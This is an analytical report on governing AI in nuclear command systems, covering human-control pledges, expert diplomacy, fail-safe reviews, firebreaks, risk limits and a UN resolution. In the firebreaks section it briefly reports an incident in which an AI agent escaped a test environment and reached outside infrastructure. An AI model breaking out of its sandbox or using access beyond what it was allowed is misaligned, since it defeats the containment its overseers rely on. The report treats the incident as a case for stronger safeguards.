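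The campaign became much more public a month later, when more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Pope's summer residence outside Rome. The Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the initiative to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and a standing assembly of laureates. The resulting Rome Declaration, formally the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), addresses AI as one part of a much larger programme of nuclear disarmament. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that the participants demanded a treaty against "the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control.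 A similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had asked states only for more dialogue about AI.

The word "reckless" made it easier for such a varied group to agree. Someone who wants no AI anywhere near nuclear weapons can support the sentence, and so can an engineer who wants better, carefully tested warning software. Governments negotiating the treaty would have to settle that disagreement. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point and said its value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

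In September 2026 two experts proposed extending the pledge to cover attacks on nuclear command systems. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* combines proposals by Melanie Sisson, a Brookings fellow, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang proposed red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that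 the two governments could not apply the phrase to different levels of automation.

Unlike earlier pledges, which covered what a state does with its own weapons, these proposals also cover what it does to its rival's command system. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, had already put forward this idea in the same dialogue. In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he suggested supplementing the Lima promise with a promise that neither country would use AI against the other's nuclear command system. This would be more useful to both sides than a second promise about launch decisions, but it would also require them to give up more, since it would restrict cyber operations that a military might want in a war.

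### Methods and money

Much of the campaigning consists of writing reports for officials and other specialists. In February 2023 the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023) devoted a chapter to the "dangerous allure" of automating nuclear command. The European Leadership Network (2023) reviewed Chinese writing on the subject to give European readers a systematic account of views in Beijing. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, held a roundtable for people from universities, industry, government and philanthropy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) turned the discussion into policy recommendations. The Rome meeting was aimed at a wider audience. Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organisation, helped to organise it, and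 its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists public awareness as one of the meeting's two purposes.

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet records each government's exact words, so readers can notice when a promise changes or disappears. In the notes to his speech, Kimball gives the example of a political declaration on military AI that the State Department drafted in 2023. The draft asked governments to keep humans in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the current version has no such clause. Kimball does not explain why the department dropped it. The clause may have seemed out of place because most countries that might sign have no nuclear weapons, but its removal complicates the argument that governments give up nothing by making the promise.

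The most elaborate method is track 2 diplomacy, in which experts without official authority discuss matters their governments find difficult (track 1 is talks between the governments themselves). Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had met eleven times by January 2025, when its members described it in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

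Before the early meetings, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI could fail. Meserole considers these among the most valuable things the dialogue produced. A government has a reason to cut corners if it believes its rival does not understand the dangers and will rush ahead. The memos showed each team that the other did understand them. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios in which an accident could have happened to either country. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese played some of these scenarios on the same team. The organisers published nothing for the first few years, and Meserole thinks this privacy, together with dinners and side conversations, helped build trust.

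The two teams also found that they used basic terms differently, so they produced Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* and a parallel Chinese glossary, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the project, says the aim was to understand why definitions of a term like "meaningful human control" differed, not merely to reach a common one.

The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, pays for the dialogue. The Arms Control Association asks its readers for memberships and gifts. The arms-control bureau of the US State Department sponsored the European Leadership Network's P5 study. Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* that Paul Dean, one of the department's arms-control officials, publicly asked those two countries to match the American promise. Washington was therefore helping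 to pay for research on a policy it already favoured, so the campaign was not simply outsiders putting pressure on governments. Saltini's recommendations still went beyond that policy, since she also called for a moratorium that none of the pledges contains.

### Did the campaigns produce the pledges?

Most of the work described above came too late to influence the 2022 texts. The Arms Control Association's report came out in February 2023, Saltini's study in November 2023 and Depp and Scharre's article in January 2024. The commission's report came earlier, and McGuire had worked at the commission before he suggested the promise at the White House. This is the clearest known path from a recommendation to a government text, though the evidence for it is largely his own recollection. Vaddi adds that think tanks and academics had been discussing AI for a few years by then. Their work may have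 made the sentence seem less strange, but he does not credit any particular group. Neither man explains how the British and French versions came about, so there is little basis for saying whether European campaigners contributed to them.

There is also good evidence that the governments were writing down existing practice. The three-power statement itself referred to "long-standing policy". According to Depp and Scharre, Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences in the 1980s. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that the new B-21 bomber would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. Shanahan spoke publicly for human control in 2019. Depp and Scharre still think the written promises were an advance, because official policy sends a stronger signal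 than a general's remarks, both inside the armed forces and abroad. The commission and McGuire seem to have changed what the United States said about launch decisions, but they probably did not change how it would have made them.

The claims about 2024 are bolder. According to the Brookings essay on Cold War crises, five years of the track 2 dialogue laid the groundwork for the Biden–Xi affirmation. Forrest told the webinar that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". Kahl, who led the American team, said more cautiously that the experts had found they agreed on human control of launch decisions, and that the presidents later endorsed the principle.

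Forrest's version is hard to believe. The glossary came out only three months before Lima, each side wrote its own definitions, and American officials had been seeking the commitment for about two years. The broader claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Kahl had been Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy before he joined the dialogue, so he could explain American policy to the Chinese team with some authority. Qian Xiao, who helped run the Chinese side, said that scholars should prepare the ground while governments were not ready to discuss the subject directly. The dialogue may have done this, but Vaddi and McGuire describe the American effort without mentioning it, and neither Sullivan nor the Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting credited it.

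The timing also suggests that agreement among experts was not enough. The experts had been meeting for almost five years when China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published that July, offers an explanation for China's reluctance. The United States had already made its own promise, so Beijing could see the request as an attempt to coax it into a commitment that Washington would keep anyway. If this is right, the early American pledge left Washington with little to offer in return and made a Chinese pledge harder to get.

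Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in September 2026, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington. The presidents agreed on a channel for AI incidents, much like the hotline Jiang proposed, but no public account of the meeting mentions red lines for nuclear systems or a definition of human control. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because Chatham House had raised emergency communication in May and the governments were already planning talks on AI. In both 2024 and 2026, governments accepted the parts of the experts' advice that restricted them least.

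### A ban on something nobody wants?

Sceptics say that the pledge forbids only what no state intends to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons would face a public outcry and lose office. It cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing to give up the decision, because they dislike handing power to anyone. McGuire's story about baffled Pentagon officials in 2021 supports the sceptics, as does how easily so many governments have accepted the principle.

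Depp and Scharre reply with the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Russian officials described in 2011 as combat-ready and in 2018 as improved. Once activated, its sensors reportedly look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they detect any, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives a relatively junior officer on duty the authority to launch. Soviet leaders wanted this because retaliation would still happen if they waited and died, which relieved them of the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. This weakens the argument about authoritarian leaders in particular, since the Soviet leaders gave up no power while they were alive and automation gave them more time to use it. Some American analysts have proposed a similar "dead hand" system for the United States.

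Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* claims that Russia "already has put nuclear weapons under autonomous control", but Depp and Scharre describe Perimeter as leaving the last step to a person. Russia could therefore keep Perimeter and truthfully promise that a human makes the decision, even though that human might be a junior officer in a bunker with no information except what the machine supplied. A simple pledge rules out a fully automatic version, which no state is known to have. To rule out Perimeter itself, governments would have to specify which human decides and what that person must be able to know, which is why Depp and Scharre want an explicit ban on dead hands.

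Supporters also reply that a pledge would be useful even if no leader wants to give up control. They fear "creeping automation", in which a military adds useful functions one at a time, without any single decision that the public could object to. Leaders' intentions can also change. McGuire says that everyone now thinks daily about a risk that few policymakers took seriously five years ago. Governments can renounce a weapon most easily before they have built it, trained people to use it and come to depend on it. A pledge is also meant to reassure rivals, who cannot see inside each other's command systems and might otherwise prepare for the worst.

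These replies show that the pledge is worth having, but a promise about the final decision protects least against creeping automation. Each added function can formally leave the decision with the president while changing what the president knows and how much time there is to think. Saltini had reached much the same conclusion within weeks of Lima. In War on the Rocks, she and Yanliang Pan warned against taking "a victory lap", because ruling out an AI takeover of the arsenal leaves most of the danger of an unintended launch in place. They worried more about software that works too fast for people to supervise, and about errors that spread unnoticed through a command system while a human remains in charge of the launch.

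## The case for safeguards beyond a human at the launch decision

Most experts who want more than a pledge begin by defending that pledge. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball says the consensus on keeping a human in the loop is the best the world has for now, but that it lacks agreed definitions, common rules, and any way to hold a government to account. He worries mainly about what happens before the launch order. Commanders under pressure might have to choose from a list of responses generated by an algorithm, and the list might omit an unusual option such as Kennedy's naval quarantine in 1962.

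Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, takes a similar view in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He says the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and acts on their behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. He separates command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible, and says advanced AI can affect each in very different ways. A model that misreads radar data impairs NC3, while one that writes a persuasive but mistaken assessment can mislead the person who holds the authority, even if that person keeps every formal power the pledges protect.

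In his July speech, Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was talking about analyzing large data streams, so the remark suggests that AI is entering the part of the process that Kimball and Shanahan worry about. It does not show that AI has come any closer to releasing a weapon.

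### How the Nuclear Threat Initiative changed its advice

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) started from a more relaxed position. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for NTI, Hruby and Miller (2021) ranked the possible uses of AI by risk. They judged decision support and more reliable communications relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, though in need of more research. They advised against automated retaliatory launch and wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until engineers understood the technology better. They also asked governments to state publicly what role human operators would have, which is roughly what the 2022 pledges did.

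Hruby and Miller warned that an adversary could corrupt a model's training data, that people could trust a model too much or too little, and that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage. But they were writing before ChatGPT, and they cited a forecast that nuclear systems would probably use rule-based software because a failure would be so serious. Decision support looks much safer under that forecast, because an engineer can read the software's rules.

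By November 2025 NTI was less confident. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. They started from a concern among NTI's advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The report gives a range of individual opinions and does not claim a consensus, so it is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how large the risk is.

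It also identified the humans in the loop as targets, a danger the 2021 paper had not stressed. A smartphone can exchange up to 200 pieces of data with a mobile-phone mast, and data brokers sell some of it. An adversary could use AI to pick out the people who run a nuclear force and send each of them tailored lies or threats by private message. Adding more people to the launch process would give such an adversary more people to deceive.

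Shaw and colleagues listed more reliable warning of an attack among the opportunities AI offers, and did not argue for keeping it out of nuclear systems. They wanted the United States to innovate when it modernises its nuclear forces instead of replacing old equipment with newer versions of the same thing. They asked Congress for a national commission on nuclear security innovation and for new ways to work with technology companies.

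In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, one of the report's authors, wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that questions of human control "are insufficient", where the report had said "may be". She said AI is already used in decision support, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. She also said that the engineers who build advanced models generally know little about nuclear operations, and that many of the officers and officials responsible for nuclear weapons know little about advanced AI. She proposed a new generation of "AI-informed" fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

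Over five years, then, decision support went from a relatively safe use of AI to a central part of NTI's case for new safeguards. But NTI was already campaigning for fail-safe reviews before it made this argument. Its paper *The Fail-Safe Review* dates the campaign to early 2020 and gives cyber threats as the main reason for the reviews. To some extent, NTI has added AI to an existing campaign, but that is a weak objection to the proposal, because a review of the whole system should be useful whichever technology has made the system less safe.

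### Fail-safe reviews

The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a paper for the European Leadership Network, traces one of its first nuclear uses to a US Air Force memorandum of 1958. Bombers on alert could take off at once but would not continue to their targets without a specific instruction, so a radio failure would stop the attack. A fail-safe review is a search for parts of a nuclear system that lack this property, where a fault, a false warning or a disloyal officer could lead to the use of a weapon.

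The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. The first lasted from 1990 to 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Three working groups and five study groups examined the weapons, the command system and possible new safety devices. They heard from experts outside government, considered dissenting views and used red teams, which play the part of an adversary.

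The committee had to judge whether the command system would both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order reliably and on time. The system could fail at either, as under the "always/never" requirement. This matters for AI because a government could make false alarms very rare just by setting its warning software to ignore weak signals, and that software would pass a review that counted only accidental launches.

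The committee studied in detail a coded electronic lock for nuclear weapons at sea and a device that could destroy a weapon after launch. The Navy had fitted the locks to its ballistic-missile submarines by 1996 or 1997, about thirty years after such locks first appeared on other American weapons. Very little is public about what happened to the destruct devices. According to at least one public statement, the Pentagon also clarified its procedures for Emergency Action Messages, the orders that tell crews to launch. Large parts of the report remain secret, including an entire paragraph on reducing risk with China. The locks are still good evidence that a review can lead to changes in the weapons.

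Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for 2022. The act required the Secretary of Defense to charter an independent committee to review the weapons, NC3 and the integrated warning and attack assessment system. NTI says the committee finished in 2024 and covered all US nuclear systems.

Almost nothing about the committee's findings is public. When Berghofer wrote in October 2025, the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review or about carrying out its recommendations, and she assumed Congress had not yet been briefed. It is unclear how closely the committee looked at AI. The passage she quotes from the act gives new threats in the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains" as the reason for the review and does not mention AI. The committee could have examined AI in the warning system, which was within its scope, but it finished its work more than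 a year before Strategic Command described AI as integral to its mission.

Williams argues that an AI-informed review would have to give up three older assumptions: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. She says governments need a better understanding of where and how they use AI, so reviewers would probably need to start with an inventory. It would have to go well beyond the launch system, because a review limited to NC3 equipment would miss, for instance, a language model that an analyst used to draft an intelligence paper.

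Reviewers could then ask, for each use of AI, what would happen if its output were wrong. Suppose a model's output wrongly indicates that an adversary is moving its missile launchers out of their garrisons. If officers can check this against the original images in the time available, the system fails safely. If they lack the images or the time to check them, the system does not pass the review, even though a person still makes every decision.

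### Firebreaks

A fail-safe review finds weaknesses but does not supply ready-made fixes. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California and the European Leadership Network are trying to produce a set of them. *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's page on the project, describes earlier recommendations on AI in nuclear operations as "tentative and scattershot" and attributes this partly to the newness of military AI and partly to the secrecy of nuclear operations.

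The project has three stages. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations first write a list of specific policies. The organisers then test the policies for the American system, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. Finally, experts on the other nuclear-armed states judge whether the policies would work there. A proposal could fail at the second stage because officers would bypass it in a crisis, or at the third because it depends on a feature of American command that other countries lack.

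The project's page describes this plan but gives no findings. The Arms Control Association published two features on the subject in its magazine in November 2026. One, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, shares its title with the September event where Shanahan spoke. The other argues that "cooperative security agreements" must supply the operational safeguards, an approach that relies more on deals between governments than a fail-safe review does.

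For now, the clearest descriptions of a firebreak come from commentary by the partner organisations. Kimball wants technical talks among the major nuclear-armed states on automated firebreaks inside command systems, which would "disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes layers of barriers that stop an AI tool from reaching data or functions outside its authorised role. Its example is an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and got into outside infrastructure. The incident shows why a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, although, as the commentary accepts, it does not show that a language model could break into a nuclear command system.

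A firebreak of this kind has a fairly clear test. It has failed if a tool exceeds the limits engineers set on what it may read and do. For example, a program that predicts equipment faults in a communications network might be allowed to read maintenance logs but have no connection through which it could message a missile crew. Engineers can test these limits without understanding how the model reasons, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can fully explain that reasoning.

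But such a barrier does not prevent bad advice from a tool that stays within its role. A program authorised to assess warnings could report a false attack through its approved channel. Automated firebreaks also have to let genuine presidential orders through, or they would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. An order based on a false AI assessment would look as genuine as any other. Kimball seems aware that technical barriers are only part of the answer. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to discover a mistake.

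Another group has begun looking for measures of this kind. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announced a project on agreements about AI and nuclear weapons that will consider from the start what Beijing and different American leaders might accept. The Firebreaks partners are testing their ideas first on the American system, where more information is public, so they may find out late that another nuclear power would never agree to them.

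### A moratorium on high-risk models

In November 2023, the European Leadership Network published a more restrictive proposal by Saltini, who asked the P5 to stop putting high-risk AI models into NC3, using a scoring system to decide which models were high-risk. The network says on its project page that the report gives the author's views, so the proposal is not necessarily the network's own.

Her research consisted of reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on the subject, followed by two workshops. At the second, experts from all five countries took part in two tabletop exercises that explored how a crisis might develop if one side believed its adversary had put AI into its command system. Saltini concluded that large language models and similar systems were the most dangerous to add, because they can be confidently wrong, produce answers nobody can fully explain, and are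 open to cyberattack. She had no such objection to the rule-based programs that nuclear forces had used since the Cold War.

Saltini (2025) argues in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that the risk of using AI depends on the model's strengths and limitations, its function, and the amount of human control and backup around it. The same language model could therefore be acceptable in a war game, where an implausible scenario might even be useful, but unacceptable as a source of strike recommendations. She thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks that already have backup and oversight.

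The moratorium would require a government to score every proposed use of AI before installing it and to refuse any that scored above an agreed limit. Unlike the pledges, this would rule out some uses of AI even if a person checked the results. But the five states have found it hard to agree on even one sentence about human control, and they would first have to agree on how to score a model and where to set the limit.

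Saltini acknowledges several difficulties. Most information about NC3 is secret, and the systems differ from country to country. AI in a neighbouring system, such as an intelligence network, can affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. States also want AI for different reasons, and some may see it as a way to make up for weaker forces. Researchers may solve some of AI's current problems while unforeseen ones appear. The neighbouring systems are probably the most serious problem for a moratorium, because a ban covering only NC3 might encourage armed forces to put the same models just outside it.

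### A limit on the probability of an accidental launch

A year after proposing the moratorium, Saltini had become critical of simple prohibitions. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that neither promising to keep a human in the loop nor excluding certain advanced models guarantees that an accident is unlikely, and that either could give governments a false sense of security. They would rather have states agree on a tolerable risk of accidental launch and then show that their systems, with or without AI, stay below it.

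The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to tell operators which safety features a reactor must have. After a large study of reactor accidents in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they gradually began to set targets for results as well. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of a reactor's operation. Operators could choose how to meet such a target. The commission gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or relies on an automatic device.

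For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. Their example of a measurable target is keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. This is ten times stricter than the 1986 reactor benchmark, though an accidental launch could be far worse than any reactor accident.

Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as a model reporting missiles that do not exist, and branches at each safeguard that might catch the error. Other systems might correct the data automatically, or operators might check the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false report moves up the chain and becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike. In simplified form, the calculation is:

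*accidental launches per year = false reports per year × chance that automatic checks miss one × chance that operators miss it × chance that leaders act on it*

Saltini and Pan give no figures for the branches, but invented figures can illustrate the method. If a model produced one serious false report every ten years, and automatic checks and operators each missed one error in a hundred, a false recommendation would reach the country's leaders about once in 100,000 years. To meet the target of 1 in 10,000,000, leaders would have to reject 99 of every 100 false recommendations.

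If automation bias leads the operators to accept half of the false reports they see, a false recommendation would reach the leaders about once in 2,000 years, and they would have to reject all but one in 5,000 such recommendations. The human is in the loop in both cases, but in the second the operators provide very little protection. The analyst would also have to add up the results for every other kind of error, so no single kind could use up the whole allowance.

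Unlike the pledges, this approach treats the human as one safeguard among several, and one that can be strong or weak. It would let a government use AI where it made the whole system safer. For example, the calculation would favour a new model that halved false alarms without weakening the other checks, whereas a moratorium might exclude it.

The figures would be very hard to establish, though. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there have been few nuclear alerts and no accidental nuclear attacks. Eighty years without an accidental launch rules out only an average rate above roughly one every 27 years, with 95 percent confidence. The target of one in ten million is far lower, so any claim to have met it would rest almost entirely on the analysts' model. Multiplying the probabilities together also gives too low a result if the safeguards tend to fail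 together, as they might if the same AI model fed both the automatic check and the operators' screens.

Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They say such methods are poor at capturing human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, so they would keep several layers of backup and some fixed rules. They also acknowledge that countries might be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence, or might find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a government could also choose convenient assumptions, produce a reassuringly low estimate, and use it to justify adding more AI.

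### Objections and replies

British officials have raised the most detailed objections to independent reviews. At a meeting in London in October 2024, they told NTI and the European Leadership Network that they opposed an American-style review, according to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). Britain has only one nuclear weapon system, while the United States has many. An in-house group already reviews the British system continuously, and the United States reviews Britain's fail-safe arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement, so the officials thought another review might be redundant.

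This is mostly an argument about wasted effort, and it is stronger for Britain than it would be for a country with a larger arsenal and no permanent reviewers. The officials conceded that outsiders could in theory review the reviewers and give additional assurance. The public knows little about the current reviews. NTI found that ministers could say nothing about the review mechanisms even to Parliament, and that the fullest public description was a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who had been in charge of the group from 2008 to 2014. Gower vouched for its work as comprehensive and independent of policy. He may well be right, but he was describing his own former staff, and he wrote the post before anyone had to review a large language model.

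Defenders of independent reviews reply that reviewers can have access to secrets without belonging to the organisation they review. Berghofer describes both American reviews as the work of semi-independent outsiders with such access. NTI also wanted the second American committee to hear from companies and scientists, and wanted Congress to oversee the results. Independent reviewers give a government honest findings, but it does not have to act on them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the US government has done so, given the silence since 2024.

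Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a fail-safe review than to the other proposals, because a government can carry one out without sharing the results. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, whose leaders have included former British, Russian and American ministers, stresses that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. A review can therefore go ahead even when relations between the nuclear powers are bad. But a secret review does little to reassure a rival. A shared moratorium or risk limit would depend much more on governments believing each other's reports about their own systems.

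Berghofer thinks governments could say more about their safeguards without revealing anything important. France's published defence code describes its system of government control, including the separation between the people who keep the weapons secure and those who would carry out an order. France updated the system in 2024 to address new threats to information security, and it reports to Parliament. Berghofer suggested that France and Britain describe their safeguards in papers for the 2026 NPT conference. The Euro-Atlantic group asked all the P5 states to consider a joint statement at the conference in support of fail-safe measures. Some countries without nuclear weapons fear that the nuclear powers will offer such measures as a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer finds this fear reasonable but says these countries should want both.

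The term "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and French officials tend to avoid it because they regard their own system as unique. Berghofer proposes that the P5 start with a glossary. NTI has held workshops on fail-safe measures with experts and officials in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but none of those governments is known to have started an American-style review as a result.

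Definitions of AI go out of date faster than any of these arrangements. Saltini's 2023 report noted that a new design could displace the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so a moratorium that named particular kinds of model might soon cover the wrong ones. A limit on the probability of an accident would not go out of date in the same way, but the probability would have to be recalculated for each new model, because an estimate for one model is a poor guide to the next. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* recommends periodic fail-safe reviews, though the two American ones were about thirty years apart.

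## The case for a United Nations demand and binding rules

Nuclear-armed states would adopt fail-safe reviews, firebreaks and risk limits alone or by agreement among themselves. The other 184 members of the United Nations would have little say, although a nuclear war would harm many of them too. Many non-nuclear states and disarmament campaigners therefore argue that nuclear-armed states have an obligation to everyone to keep humans in control, and should not treat it as a policy they can revise at will. They also regard human control as a stopgap, because they believe only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove the danger.

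### The disarmament argument

Diplomats made this case in autumn 2025 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. South Africa called it "unjustifiable" that the majority of states, which have renounced nuclear weapons, would have to bear the consequences of their use. Mozambique applied the complaint to AI, warning that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare". Both statements appear in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

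The complaint rests partly on the bargain in the NPT. Its non-nuclear members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and all its members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Non-nuclear states that take this bargain seriously have little reason to be grateful for a pledge of human control, because the governments making it already owe them much more and each government words its own pledge.

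Supporters of elimination argue that human control prevents only one route to nuclear war. A leader can still order a strike deliberately, or because of a false alarm that has nothing to do with AI. Mexico told the committee that total elimination was the only guarantee against the risk, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). This is hard to dispute, since nobody can launch weapons that do not exist. But it leaves open what governments should do about AI in the years or decades before the weapons are eliminated.

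Some disarmament supporters also fear that safer arsenals will look more acceptable. During the same debates, Equatorial Guinea objected to a Japanese draft on nuclear disarmament because the draft seemed to separate legitimate nuclear-armed states from illegitimate ones. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the country denied that any nuclear weapon could be "responsible or acceptable". A demand for human control could invite the same objection, because it concerns how governments manage weapons that the objectors want them to give up.

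### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico tried to satisfy both concerns in a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command. It began consulting other governments in July 2025 and presented the text on 30 October. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other leading sponsors. All six countries belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, connects the region's work on AI to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America and the Caribbean. He describes Latin America as trying to prevent the integration of AI into NC3, which goes further than Mexico's resolution.

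The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the preamble, the Assembly reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use and adds that measures to reduce risk are no substitute for disarmament. The first three operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's requests, each include the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

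Two paragraphs of the preamble describe the risks. One covers the loss of human control, warning that AI-driven decision-making could distort the information around a decision and shorten the time for it, especially at the point of launch, making accidental, unintended or unauthorised use more likely. The other covers faulty software, including malfunctions, intrusions and "hallucinations", the confident false statements that language models sometimes produce. It also lists automation bias as a technical limitation of AI and links it to training data and algorithm design. This is confused, since automation bias is mainly a failing of the people who use the software, and engineers cannot remove it just by improving the data.

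In the preamble, the Assembly then takes note of the Biden–Xi affirmation, made in Lima, and urges other states to make similar declarations. It also notes the French and British policy of human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions. The United States had joined that broader promise in 2022, but the resolution mentions it only for the narrower Lima affirmation with China.

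In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand covers much more than the choice to use the weapons, extending to the satellites, the warning centres and the links that carry an order. It also has no qualifier like "critical", which limits the three-power statement. However, it does not ban AI from any of these systems, and the Assembly did not define control or oversight. A government could say that an officer who watches an automated warning system and can switch it off provides both.

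In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet published a policy of human control to do so, and to state that AI-enabled systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It wants the policies to involve "operationalizing" the principle as well as affirming it. This is probably the most ambitious request in the text, because no existing pledge explains how control works in practice. The Assembly then softens the request by asking states to report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Since "nuclear-weapon States" can mean only the P5, the other four nuclear-armed states could argue that paragraph 2, unlike paragraph 1, does not apply to them.

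Paragraph 3 calls for governments to work out common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums and meetings of treaty members. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. Mexico stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process. These limits made it easier to support but left nobody responsible for following it up.

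### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, but delegations were already explaining their votes on 3 November, and Mexico had expected the vote on 31 October.

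The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Central African Republic joined the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

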